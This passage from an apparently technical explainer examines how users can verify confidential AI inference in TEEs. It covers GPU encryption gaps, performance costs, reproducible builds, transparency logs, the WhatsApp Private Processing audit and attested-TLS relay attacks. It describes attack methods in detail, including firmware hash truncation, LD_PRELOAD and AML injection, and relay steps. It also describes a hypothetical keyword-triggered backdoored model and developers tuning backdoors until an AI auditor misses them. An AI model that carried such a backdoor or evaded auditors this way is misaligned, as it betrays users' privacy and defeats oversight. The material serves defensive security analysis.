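The 140 GB model in the example does not fit in an H100's 80 GB of memory. Several GPUs have to share it, and they exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory chips nor NVLink, so confidential traffic between H100s had to take a slower route through the host.

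NVIDIA has since released a mode called Protected PCIe for systems of eight linked GPUs of this generation. According to Gu and colleagues, the mode encrypts PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and a GPU, but leaves NVLink unencrypted for speed. Someone who could tap NVLink might therefore change the results passing between GPUs even if every weight had been loaded correctly.

The newer Blackwell generation closes this gap. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the B200 and B300 encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs. A user comparing two services with matching hashes should therefore also ask which GPUs each service uses.

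Both generations still use the staging buffer. It adds delay and forces NVIDIA to protect each kind of data separately, which makes it easy to overlook something like the unencrypted pointers. The TDISP standard would let a confidential virtual machine check a device and then give it direct access to private memory over an encrypted connection. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO.

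Linux gained initial support for the necessary encryption and device authentication in February 2026. In June, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) still described TDISP as a future option for the system it tested.

### What the protection costs

A provider has less reason to turn on a GPU's TEE if doing so reduces the number of customers the GPU can serve. In the 2025 Berkeley test, a busy GPU lost little throughput with its TEE on, although users waited 16% longer for the first token. Measurements from 2026 vary much more.

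In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) tested two models on a rented Google Cloud machine. Asad and Grunseid compared protected and unprotected runs on the same eight-B200 server. NVIDIA tested its B300 with inference software adapted to the TEE. Yin and Wang (2026), of the TEE company Phala, tested the B300 and the RTX Pro 6000.

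| Source | GPU | Loss of throughput | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | One H100 | 2.9% | Llama-3-8B, 64 requests at once |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100 | 15% and 17% | Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B, fixed request rates |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four and eight B200s | 1.5% and about 3% | Adapted software, long answers |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | 34–39% | Standard version of the SGLang engine |
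| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% | Adapted software, 4 to 256 requests at once |
| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | 13–27% | Language model serving |

Wang and colleagues' figures are recalculated as a share of normal throughput to match the other rows. Their paper divides by the lower, protected throughput, which gives 17.7% and 21.1%. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen throughput results reached that level. Several of these companies sell TEE products, yet their results differ enough that no single percentage seems safe to quote.

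Most of the variation comes from how the software uses the GPU. Yin and Wang found that the GPU's own arithmetic ran at 99.8% of normal speed, and attributed the slowdown to the connection between the GPU and the virtual machine. To generate each token, the CPU sends the GPU many small jobs. Asad and Grunseid found that submitting a job took about 3.5 microseconds normally and 15.7 with protection on. In a test with the vLLM engine, the extra time for about 185 submissions added 2.3 milliseconds to each step, and throughput fell by a third.

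The standard version of SGLang has a different problem, because it normally copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one, but the TEE forces the GPU to wait for the copy. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate worker and bundled the small jobs, which cut the loss on a single GPU to under 1%. With several GPUs, NVLink encryption adds overhead that software can reduce but not remove. On eight B200s, this overhead was highest for short answers, at 14% for 256 tokens compared with 1% for 2,048.

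Other tests show the same dependence on workload. Tinfoil (2026) found that the time between tokens on Blackwell rose by about 1% with an adapted engine and by more than 100% with few simultaneous requests. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that overhead on the H200 was high for small batches and short inputs and fell as either grew.

Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% extra capacity for a setup like theirs and then testing the actual workload. With protection on, their larger model stopped gaining throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests instead of 40. A provider that measured the overhead only under light use could run out of capacity sooner than expected.

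Loading also takes longer. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, transfer speed to the GPU fell from 51.6 GB per second to 3.5, and in another the protected rate was about 10. At these protected rates, moving 140 GB to one GPU would take 14 to 40 seconds instead of about 3. This delay adds to the one from dm-verity, but both end once the weights are loaded.

### After the weights are loaded

dm-verity checks the weights as they leave the disk. It has no role once they are in GPU memory, where the main protection is the firewall that keeps out the host. If the firewall works, it should block a host from editing weights in memory as Eclypsium did in its demonstration. It does not protect them from bugs in the measured software.

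Memory can also change without anyone writing to it. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to do this to the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA GPU, and the flipped bits reduced the accuracy of AI models by up to 80%. The usual defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to detect and repair such damage. This was enough against earlier GPU attacks, but *GPUThor* (2026) uses uneven access patterns to attack GPUs with error correction switched on.

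The risk to a confidential GPU in a data centre is probably smaller than these results suggest. The H100 uses a different type of memory from the GPU tested in *GPUHammer*. The attacker also has to run code on the same GPU as the victim, which is difficult when one confidential virtual machine has the whole GPU. A service that lets several customers share a GPU is more exposed.

Adapters cause a more ordinary problem, because the engine can load one without changing the base model's Merkle root. The provider can rule out unverified adapters by putting the adapter on the verified disk too, or by using measured software that accepts no adapters. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a check has to cover the base model, the adapter and whether they belong together. They say that existing systems cannot do this efficiently when a service combines models, adapters and prompts at runtime.

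Some inference engines can also replace the weights while running, for example to load a newly trained version. dm-verity does not check weights that arrive over the network. The measured software can disable this function, or it can hash each new set of weights and add the hash to a run-time register, such as one of Intel's RTMRs, before using the weights. If it records the hash, a user can detect the change by requesting a new attestation report, but a report from before the update would still describe the old model.

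Hashing the weights again in GPU memory would catch changes that the software had not recorded. Spoczynski and Melara give an example command that checks a running model every 30 seconds, and their Merkle trees let a program rehash only the parts that an update has changed. They wrote their code for Intel GPUs, but a measured program could probably do the same inside an NVIDIA GPU's TEE. A brief change between two checks would still go undetected.

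The engine's settings can also make it alter the weights. If a setting turns on quantisation during loading, dm-verity delivers the correct 16-bit weights, but the GPU computes with 4-bit versions. The Merkle root matches with or without quantisation, so the user can detect the change only if the measurement also covers the engine's settings.

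## What the hash says about the serving stack

The measurement has to cover the engine's settings and the rest of the serving stack. The user also needs a reference value for software that somebody has examined, and that value is often harder to get than the measurement.

Suppose a provider writes a serving program that secretly sends every tenth request to a cheaper model, then publishes the program's hash as the reference value. The measured hash will match the reference value because both are computed from the program that contains the diversion.

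A hash from the provider is still useful if the provider publishes it to everyone and cannot withdraw it, because users can then tell that they all get the same program and see when it changes. To find out what the program does, someone outside the provider has to connect the hash to code that people can read.

Few vendors make it possible to check the hash. The security blog Unmitigated Risk traces the problem to TPM chips. These could report hashes of what a machine had booted, but nobody built a system for distributing the correct values, so a verifier had nothing to compare the report with. Standard formats for reference values now exist, but vendors have been slow to publish the values themselves. In a December 2025 survey by the market research firm IDC, 84% of respondents named checking attestations as their top challenge with TEEs.

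### From source code to measurement

An open-source program reaches the TEE in three steps. A compiler turns the source code into a binary, a build tool packs the binaries and settings into an image, and the chip measures the image at launch. Anyone who has the image can predict its measurement. Getting the same image from the same source code is harder, because build tools may record the time of the build or fetch the newest version of a library. Two people who start from identical source code can therefore get unrelated hashes.

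A *reproducible build*, such as Cohere's, fixes all of these details. A user doesn't have to compile anything if somebody they trust has done so and got the same hash as the provider. A matching hash doesn't protect the user against a flaw in the source code or a malicious compiler that everybody uses.

If a build isn't reproducible, a reviewer can compile the source, compare the result with the provider's binary, and check whether each difference is harmless. This is slow, and a backdoor may need only one changed instruction. Alternatively, an independent party can build the image from the public source and sign its hash. The user then has to trust that this party used the published code.

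An audit of WhatsApp shows what can go wrong in a build. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, designed a service called Private Processing to summarise users' encrypted messages without letting its own staff read them. The service runs in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, with H100 GPUs for the language model. Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine it before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports that six consultants with access to the source code and running machines found 28 problems in four weeks, eight of them of high severity.

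One of the eight was that outsiders could not reproduce the images. Meta's developers even compiled the firmware by hand and kept it in internal storage. Hess and colleagues explain how a single engineer could take advantage of this:

1. The firmware should compare the full 32-byte hash of each boot file with the expected one. The engineer changes it to compare only the first 4 bytes.
2. Genuine boot files still pass, so nobody notices in testing. Meta approves the new measurement as part of a routine update.
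3. The engineer tries out variations of a malicious initrd until one has a hash with the right first 4 bytes. This takes about 2³², or 4.3 billion, attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage.
4. The host supplies the malicious initrd, the firmware accepts it, and the measurement equals the approved value.

Meta now builds its images automatically from recorded source code and lists the version and hash of every outside component. A lone engineer would find it much harder to make such a change unnoticed. But outsiders still cannot reproduce the images, so Hess and colleagues consider the problem only partly solved.

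Some services compile their code on the protected machine. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (Bednar, 2026) examines Venice, an AI service that encrypts prompts to a key held in a TEE. The gateway that decrypts them runs a development version of its framework and builds its code at start-up, using files stored from earlier builds. A measurement of such a machine may identify the build instructions, but it doesn't identify the resulting program.

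### Public logs of releases

A provider could also publish a sound reference value but give a different one to a few chosen users. A *transparency log* is meant to prevent this. It is a public list of releases that lets the provider add entries but not remove them.

Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, its service for running AI requests from Apple devices. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple publishes every production build to the log, and the devices connect only to servers whose measurements match an entry. Apple has also released a virtual environment where researchers can run and examine the software.

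If Apple wanted to run a version that stored prompts, it would have to add that version to the log, where researchers could find it, because devices would refuse to send requests to an unlogged version. Apple therefore could not give the altered version to one user while hiding it from everyone else. The log doesn't prevent Apple from releasing bad software, and it helps only if somebody examines the builds. Apple also writes the device software that does the checking, so a user who distrusts Apple entirely gains much less.

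For WhatsApp's log, Meta sends the measurement of each release to Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which signs a proof that the measurement is in the log. The WhatsApp app does not connect to a server without this proof. The app checks only the first server directly, and that server checks the machines that run the language model and the output filter.

Hess and colleagues judged this design by "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may run for a while as long as somebody is likely to discover it. That might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it doesn't help the users whose messages pass through the server in the meantime. The audit therefore recommends a fixed limit on the time between logging a measurement and publishing the image. If Meta has to hold an image back, for example because it fixes a secret vulnerability, an independent reviewer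 should examine the changes and publish the result.

Everyone also has to see the same log. Cloudflare signed each period's entry separately, so if it colluded with Meta, it could show one researcher a certain hash for a period and later show another researcher a different one. They would discover this only by comparing every entry. The audit suggests making each digest depend on the one before:

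D_new = SHA-256(D_old ‖ hash of the new release)

Two researchers whose latest digests agree would then know that their whole histories agree. Meta had not adopted this by the end of the review. It replied that an attack would need two companies to work together, and that later versions would not rely on trusting any particular outside party.

The consultants also found an easier way to bypass the log. Cloudflare kept several logs for Meta, including test logs that nobody monitored, and the app didn't check which log a proof came from. An engineer could have registered a malicious image in a test log and used that image to serve real users. The app now accepts proofs only from a fixed set of logs.

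### Components that the provider keeps secret

Meta does not publish the model weights or system prompts of Private Processing. It puts their hashes in the log and shows the files only to reviewers who have signed a confidentiality agreement.

The way Meta computed these hashes had a flaw. It hashed the contents of each file, put the results in alphabetical order of file name, and hashed them together, but it left out the names. Hess and colleagues give the example of a folder with one prompt for long conversations and one for short ones:

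| File name in the reviewed folder | File name in the altered folder | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `summarize_long_conversations.json` | `ignored.json` | Long prompt |
| `summarize_short_conversations.json` | `summarize_long_conversations.json` | Short prompt |

Both folders have the same hash. With the altered folder, the service would use the short prompt for long conversations, and every check would still pass. An engineer could do the same with model files by including a file that the software ignores during the review, then renaming it so that the software loads it. Tinfoil's Modelwrap avoids this problem because it hashes a whole disk image, including the file names.

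The audit's summary lists the flaw as resolved, but its detailed review of the fixes lists it as unresolved and gives Meta's reasons for leaving it. Meta argued that these files cannot contain code that the machine would run, and that its code reviews and access controls make the attack harder. The first argument applies better to stolen messages than to altered answers, since a swapped prompt changes the output without running new code.

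Some researchers propose having an AI model review secret code. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (2025), a public model checks the private code against the user's concerns during attestation, which gives the user a "soft guarantee". *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) uses attestation to tie an AI audit to the code examined, so the user can be confident that the audit concerns the right code. The auditor may still have missed something, and a dishonest developer could test versions of a backdoor against the public model until it fails to notice one.

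### Updates and old versions

Every update changes the measurement, so most clients have to accept several hashes at once. If a client accepts twenty, a match proves only that one of twenty programs is running, and the operator chooses which. Somebody has to examine all of them, because the user is only as safe as the worst program on the list. This can be a lot of work. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how teemoon, which makes an app for the TEE inference provider NEAR AI, reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's images between July and November 2026.

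If the provider can add hashes to the list without leaving a public record, the list is no better than a single hash supplied by the provider. The list can instead be built into the client, but then the client needs an update whenever the server does. A public log lets outsiders see each new entry without requiring client updates.

Old log entries are also a risk. When the consultants examined WhatsApp, proofs from the log never expired, so an engineer could have brought back an old image with a publicly known vulnerability and the app would have accepted it. Meta now rejects proofs for images after three weeks, which still lets a vulnerable version pass for up to that long. Hess and colleagues had suggested 24 hours. They also recommended building a minimum version number into the app and raising it with each app update.

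The attestation report also includes the chip's firmware version. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains that the app used to trust this number, although an attacker who had compromised an old version could make that firmware report a newer one. The app now checks the number against AMD's certificate for the signing key, which compromised firmware cannot forge, and rejects versions below a minimum. Meta also fixed a flaw that let an attacker reuse old attestation reports.

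### Inputs that the measurement misses

Besides the memory that the chip measures at launch, a virtual machine needs certificates, network addresses and a description of the hardware from the host. Some of these differ from machine to machine, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the measurement. But the measured software then has to treat the omitted inputs as if an attacker had written them.

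WhatsApp's software didn't always do so. The host supplied a disk image with configuration files, which no measurement covered. One of the files set *environment variables*, which are settings that Linux passes to a program when it starts. One such variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, tells Linux to load an extra library into the program first. A malicious engineer could have put a library on the disk, disguised as a log proof called `evil.json`, and set `LD_PRELOAD` to load it. The library would have run with full privileges inside the TEE, and the measurement would still have matched. Meta now accepts only a fixed set of variables and restricts the characters and length of their values.

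The hardware description caused a similar problem. The host gives the virtual machine ACPI tables, which list the available devices and can contain small programs for setting them up, written in a language called AML. The Linux kernel runs these programs during start-up. The tables are not part of the initial memory, so they don't affect the launch measurement. The 2025 attack BadAML exploits these programs.

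The consultants tested this on WhatsApp's virtual machines with a table for a made-up device. During start-up, the kernel ran the table's program, which wrote a value they had chosen to an address they had chosen in the protected memory. An attacker could use such writes to take over the machine. Meta replaced the firmware with a version that checks the tables against an expected hash, and included that hash in the measurement. IBM's engineers used the same method for the kernel and its command line.

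Two further flaws concerned the model and the GPU. A program checked the weights and prompts against the log before the main service started. When the consultants altered one of the files, the program reported an error and stopped, but the main service started anyway. The virtual machine also switched on the GPU's protected mode without verifying the GPU's attestation report. An engineer could have connected a device that imitated a protected GPU, recorded the data, and forwarded the work to an unprotected one. Meta fixed both problems, and the consultants confirmed that the service no longer starts if the file check fails.

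By the end of the review, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28 problems, partly fixed four and left the other eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. Trail of Bits writes that Meta has patched all the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy model. That is slightly generous, because two of the eight high-severity problems were only partly fixed: the builds that outsiders cannot reproduce, and the controls over which AMD chips the app trusts. The firm also did not fully analyse the open-source software that runs the language model, which matters most for whether the model's answers are right.

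Other companies have made similar mistakes. Kang and colleagues audited six TEE-based inference systems and found nine recurring kinds of failure. Verification could pass with the wrong model, unchecked generation settings, or no evidence that the CPU and GPU had worked on the same request.

The person who changes a setting might not work for the provider. Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) reports that in June an attacker used a flaw in the company's management interface to add a script to some customers' confidential virtual machines. The script ran before the customer's software and may have read secrets from the decrypted environment variables. A customer could detect such a script through attestation only if the measurement covered it and somebody checked again after the change.

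### Gateways outside the TEE

The TEE's measurement doesn't cover the machines of any companies that forward the request. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the Dragos investigation also found a router that forwarded some of its traffic to an AI inference marketplace without telling its customers. The researchers traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems they could not identify. They also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt.

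Those tokens amount to a system prompt that the user cannot see. If such a seller forwarded requests to a TEE, the unaltered model would correctly answer the altered prompt, and the attestation report would be accurate.

A gateway can also change the answer on its way back. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) considers a firm that runs an approved model inside the TEE, then edits its outputs outside before they reach users. Every signature from the TEE still verifies. The concealment works if a regulator or the firm itself checks the signatures, but a user who compares the signature with the text on the screen would notice the edit, provided that the signature covers the whole answer. To notice hidden tokens, the user needs a signature that also covers the prompt.

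### When the approved code misbehaves

Even if the measurement covers everything and the user has the right reference value, the approved code may still have a bug. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an attacker used a vulnerability in the SGLang engine to run code on one of the company's servers in November. The attacker could have observed requests as the server processed them, including those in confidential mode.

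Miller explains that the attack used SGLang's web address for sending new weights to a running engine, which may execute code contained in that data. Administrators should protect this address with a password, but NEAR AI's configuration never set one. A second bug, in the company's own proxy, let an outside request reach the address. NEAR AI reports no altered answers, but someone who can run code next to the model can probably alter its answers too, and the launch measurement would stay the same.

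NEAR AI had published its code and configuration, and teemoon's reviewers noticed the missing password as early as August. In September they noted that the proxy was the only barrier between outside requests and the administrator's functions. But they missed both the function that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. At Venice, four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed an encryption flaw that another researcher later reported. The only professional audit of this software that Miller knows of is a 2025 audit of dstack, the framework that NEAR AI and Phala both build on. Publishing code makes it possible to find flaws, but these cases suggest that users shouldn't take a lack of reported flaws as evidence that the code has none.

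Approved code can also contain a switch that developers added to make testing easier and that turns off the protection. According to Miller, the Phala server from which the attacker read requests in November was running in a developer bypass mode, and another developer had previously reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. A careful reviewer can see a switch's position if it is part of the measured settings, but has to assume that it might be on if the host can set it after launch.

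A backdoor may also be in the weights. If the Merkle root was computed from a backdoored model, a check against it will pass and confirm only that this model is the one being served. Hess and colleagues give an example in which Meta's engineers train a model to produce much longer answers, padded with invisible characters, whenever a message contains certain keywords. The answers are encrypted, but anyone watching the network can see how long they are and so learn who used the keywords. Making all answers look about the same length would weaken this signal. Meta left the problem unresolved, arguing that such an attack would be sophisticated and would reveal little about users whose identities are hidden.

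Model files can also contain ordinary malicious code. WhatsApp's servers originally loaded weights in Python's pickle format, which can execute commands when a program opens the file. Meta has since switched to an engine that doesn't accept this format. The switch removes this way of hiding code in a model file, but it doesn't reveal what the model has learned.

### Proving that a guardrail ran

If nobody can vouch for a model's behaviour, a provider might still prove that its answers went through a filter. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan et al., 2026) proposes this for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. The filter, called a *guardrail*, checks what an agent receives, writes or does. Proof is useful because a developer could advertise a guardrail without ever switching it on.

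In their system, the developer puts an open-source guardrail into a public wrapper program, *f*, which runs in a TEE. After the TEE has measured *f*, the developer loads the private agent into it. For each request *x*, *f* passes the agent's work through the guardrail, returns a response *r*, and obtains a signed document that contains the measurement of *f* and the value

d = Hash(x, r)

The user compares the measurement with the public code's measurement and recomputes *d* from the request and the response. If both match, the response came through that guardrail, and the developer hasn't had to reveal the agent. The system can also use Hash(r) alone, but then the document wouldn't show whether a gateway had changed the request.

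Jin and colleagues tested the system by altering the guardrail's code, the signed document or the response. Verification caught all 210 attempts. Running in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves made the guardrail and the agent 25–38% slower, and each signed document added a tenth of a second. The machine cost about 18 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one, because the whole program has to fit in the enclave's memory.

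Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise this as a proof of safety. The guardrail in one test, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and search for harmful answers that get past it. The TEE also doesn't measure the agent, which might bypass the guardrail if it can run commands inside the enclave. The researchers therefore suggest accepting only agents that consist of prompts and contain no executable code.

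The test system also relied on models outside the TEE, using GPT-5.1 through an API for the agent and Llama Guard through OpenRouter. The signed document shows which service the program called, but not which model answered. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services. They also assume that Amazon measures the code correctly and protects the keys, so the proof is useful against a dishonest agent developer but not a dishonest Amazon.

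### Proving what the code can do

*Formal verification* can give stronger assurance than reading the code or testing it on examples. Researchers state a property and prove mathematically that the program has it in every execution their model of the program covers. Kang presents two systems that combine such proofs with attestation. The proof establishes what the approved program does, and the attestation report shows that this program is running.

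Verity, a service designed for verification, runs the small language model Qwen3-0.6B. Kang reports a proof that each successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. This rules out a kind of error that the usual checks for memory errors would miss. A model stores intermediate results in a cache while it generates text. If the program reused part of the cache from Alice's medical question when answering Bob's next question, her data could affect his answer, even though the program read only memory it was allowed to read.

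Bastion proves that an existing program, llama2.c, cannot create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. It does this without changing the program's source code. The proof covers the compiled executable, so the user doesn't have to trust the compiler to preserve these properties. Bastion doesn't prove that the answers are correct. Its proof holds for any weights in the format of Llama-2-7B, so a provider can update the weights without redoing it, but it also holds for weights with a backdoor.

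Both systems still depend on the chip to report the right software and protect its memory. The client also has to check the attestation report against the approved version before sending any data. Bastion's users must also trust whatever program reads from the private channel, because that program could write the answer to a log.

These proofs would rule out some of the failures at other providers, such as a program that logs prompts to the host's disk. They don't yet cover the software those providers use. A 70-billion-parameter model is more than a hundred times the size of Qwen3-0.6B, and an engine such as SGLang has many functions that llama2.c lacks, including the one NEAR AI's attacker exploited.

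## Making sure the user is talking to the measured machine

Suppose a provider runs the unaltered 70-billion-parameter model in one TEE and a quantised version on a hundred ordinary machines. When a user asks for an attestation report, the provider forwards the user's nonce to the TEE and returns the TEE's report, which passes all six checks. An ordinary machine then answers the user's prompt, so the report describes a machine that did not process the prompt.

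*Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), which introduced Intel's RA-TLS protocol, calls it a relay attack when a machine presents another machine's properties as its own. The usual defence is to put an encryption key in the report.

### A key in the report

The exchange works as follows:

1. The user's program sends a nonce *n*.
2. The software in the TEE generates a key pair and keeps the private key in protected memory. It requests a report from the chip with Hash(*n* ‖ *pk*) in the REPORT_DATA field.
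3. The user's program receives the report and the public key *pk*. Besides making the usual checks, it recomputes the hash from its own *n* and the *pk* it received.
4. The program encrypts the prompt to *pk*, together with a new key for protecting the answer.

The ordinary machines in the example can no longer read the prompt or produce an answer that the user's program accepts. If the provider replaces *pk* with its own key, the hash doesn't match, and changing the hash would invalidate the chip's signature. The provider can still block the exchange, but the user would notice.

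All of this depends on the measured software generating the key itself and never releasing it. The chip signs whatever 64 bytes it receives, so it would also sign the hash of a key that the provider made elsewhere. Source code reviewers therefore have to check where the key comes from.

Most services use TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, instead of encrypting each prompt directly to *pk*. TLS 1.3 begins with an exchange called the *handshake*, in which the client sends *gˣ* and the server sends *gʸ*. Each side keeps its exponent secret, and both compute *gˣʸ* and derive the connection's keys from it. The server also signs the handshake with a longer-lived private key, normally the one for its website certificate. Attested TLS adds the attestation report to this process. RA-TLS puts the report inside the certificate, so developers don't have to change their TLS software.

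An ordinary certificate gives the user little protection against the provider, because the provider owns the web address and can install a valid certificate on any machine.

### Replaying an old report

Step 1 is easy to leave out, and WhatsApp's Private Processing originally did. Trail of Bits explains that Private Processing's reports contained no timestamp and no random value from the client. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and TLS keys, then set up a fake server anywhere. The app would have accepted the saved report indefinitely.

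Stealing a key once is usually much easier than keeping control of a TEE. Without a nonce, however, a single theft permanently lets the thief read the prompts and answer them with any model.

Meta's report now includes the random number that the client sends at the start of each TLS handshake, so a report saved from one connection fails on the next. For new systems, Trail of Bits recommends using a value derived from the handshake messages instead. That value ties the report to more of the connection than the random number does.

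### Diversion to another TEE

A fresh report that contains a key still doesn't show whose machine produced it. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) analysed RA-TLS and a similar proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises TLS. Both protocols send the attestation report in place of the usual certificate. The client learns what software the server runs but doesn't verify the server's identity, so someone who controls the network can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

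Diverting a user to another server with the same measurement doesn't change the model if the measurement covers the weights. The danger is a compromised TEE whose reports clients still accept. Sardar and colleagues warn that one such TEE anywhere could undermine all connections of this kind. A provider already controls where its traffic goes, so it would need only a compromised TEE to serve a different model.

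Checking an ordinary certificate as well would stop an outsider from diverting the connection, but the provider could still divert it. A client could also demand proof of who owns the machine, as *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes.

### Relaying a fresh report

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied protocols in which the TEE sends its report during the handshake. They described these protocols mathematically and used a program called ProVerif to search for sequences of messages that would violate the following property:

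Client(*ev*, *x*) ∧ Server(*ev*, *y*) ⇒ *x* = *y*

The connection on which the client accepts a report must have the same secret as the connection on which the TEE issued it. Otherwise, somebody has moved the report from one connection to another.

The researchers tested this property for three secrets. Level 1 is the shared value *gˣʸ*, level 2 is the key that protects the client's last handshake message, and level 3 is the key that protects the client's data, which here means the prompt. They compared seven ways of tying the report to the connection:

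| What the TEE puts in the report | Used by | Highest level reached |
|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS random number | Meta's Private Processing | None |
| Separate attestation nonce | – | None |
| Early exporter, a value computed from the client's first message | – | 1 |
| Server's public key | – | None |
| Nonce and early exporter | – | 1 |
| Nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | None |
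| Nonce, public key and early exporter | An IETF proposal, since withdrawn | 1 |

The researchers' own method reaches level 2, and they think level 3 may be impossible during the handshake without further assumptions. The key that encrypts the client's data depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake. The TEE must send its report before that point, so the report cannot contain a value derived from that key.

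What an attacker needs depends on the method. If the report contains only a random number from the client, the attacker needs only an uncompromised TEE that answers attestation requests. The attacker forwards the number to that TEE, receives a genuine report, and presents it on a connection that ends at another machine. A provider could do this without stealing any secrets, as in the opening example.

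If the report also contains the server's public key, the attacker needs the matching private key:

1. The client opens a connection to the attacker's machine and sends a nonce.
2. The attacker forwards the nonce to the honest TEE, which returns a fresh report containing the nonce and its public key.
3. The attacker chooses its own secret exponent for the connection to the client and signs the handshake with the stolen private key.
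4. The report and the signature both pass. The client sends its prompt to the attacker's machine, which can answer with any model.

The nonce limits how long an attacker can use the stolen key. Once the honest TEE restarts with a new key, its reports no longer match the stolen key. In the original WhatsApp design, the attacker could have kept using the saved report.

The table may understate Meta's protection. The attack that Trail of Bits described required the TLS keys as well as the saved report, which suggests that Meta's reports were tied to a TLS key even before Meta added the nonce. If they still are, an attacker would also need that key for a relay.

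OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) is the public vulnerability entry for the flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for computing on confidential data. It describes relay attacks that use TLS keys extracted from the TEE. The attack is difficult and requires local access, and its severity score is 7.5 out of 10. The entry gives no complete workaround.

Sardar (2026), in *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, notes that published attacks on TEE hardware scored between 2.5 and 5.9 and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in the field. The scores are weak support for this conclusion. Two of the listed hardware attacks have no score, probably because chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, not because the attacks do little harm.

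Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems and Privasys, which also makes attested TLS software, nevertheless acknowledged that their products were affected, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its prototype. Sardar's timeline lists no similar response from Meta. By September, *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) counted eleven published vulnerability entries, several for the same flaw in different products or databases. Two newer entries for Cocos AI scored 9.1.

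OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) lists a relay flaw in older versions of Edgeless Systems' Contrast. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026) reported a critical error in the Privasys client programs that verify attestation challenges.

### How likely is a leaked key?

Most of the disagreement is about the stolen private key. *TEE Anchor* counts a protocol as robust against relay if the report contains the server's certificate, while Sardar and his colleagues assume that the key behind such a certificate may leak. According to the minutes of the IETF's *SEAT Working Group meeting* in March 2026, Ionuț Mihalcea of Arm asked why the analysis considers only a leak of this key, when a different one might leak instead. Sardar replied that this was the case in which the attack works. He added that the key might leak only briefly, or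 through the procedure that loads it into the TEE.

The relay is useful to an attacker who got into a TEE once, perhaps through a bug like NEAR AI's, and wants to keep intercepting connections after the bug is fixed. An attacker who can read the TEE's memory at any time doesn't need a relay, because they can take each connection's keys as they appear.

A provider may also have the key without stealing it. Services often install the same certificate and private key on many machines so they can all answer at one web address. If the provider copies that key into its TEEs from outside, it can sign handshakes on any machine it owns. It can then relay the report without breaking into a TEE, and the report's measurement will still be correct. To prevent this, the measured software has to create its key inside the TEE and refuse any key supplied from outside.

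### Attesting after the handshake, or before the connection

*The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026), by an engineering executive at the security company Anjuna, argues that the flaw lies in one style of protocol. The link between the TEE's report and the connection fails, while the hardware still isolates programs and the report is still genuine. That is a fair description of the research, which assumes sound hardware, but it doesn't help a user whose service relies on a vulnerable protocol.

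Van Lare recommends releasing secrets only after attestation. A verifier checks each TEE and gives it a secret if it passes. The two ends of a connection then use that secret to set it up. An ordinary machine never receives the secret, so it cannot take the TEE's place. Anjuna sells software that works this way.

This suits a laboratory that runs its own TEEs, because the laboratory can operate the verifier. If the user is a member of the public, the provider would probably operate the verifier and could give the secret to other machines. The secret also has to reach the right TEE, which again requires a key in the attestation report. Van Lare's claim that an impostor running identical software would fail attestation holds for an ordinary machine, but not for a compromised TEE whose reports verifiers still accept.

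Sardar prefers to attest after the handshake, when both sides have all the keys. In slides signed Usama and Tiru (2026), he and Tirumaleswar Reddy of Nokia explain how to do this with a TLS *exporter*, a function that derives an extra secret from a completed connection. With nonce *n* and output length *L*, both sides compute

*E* = TLS-Exporter("attestationRD", *n*, *L*)

and the TEE puts Hash(*pk* ‖ *E*) in its report. The client computes *E* from its own connection and checks the hash.

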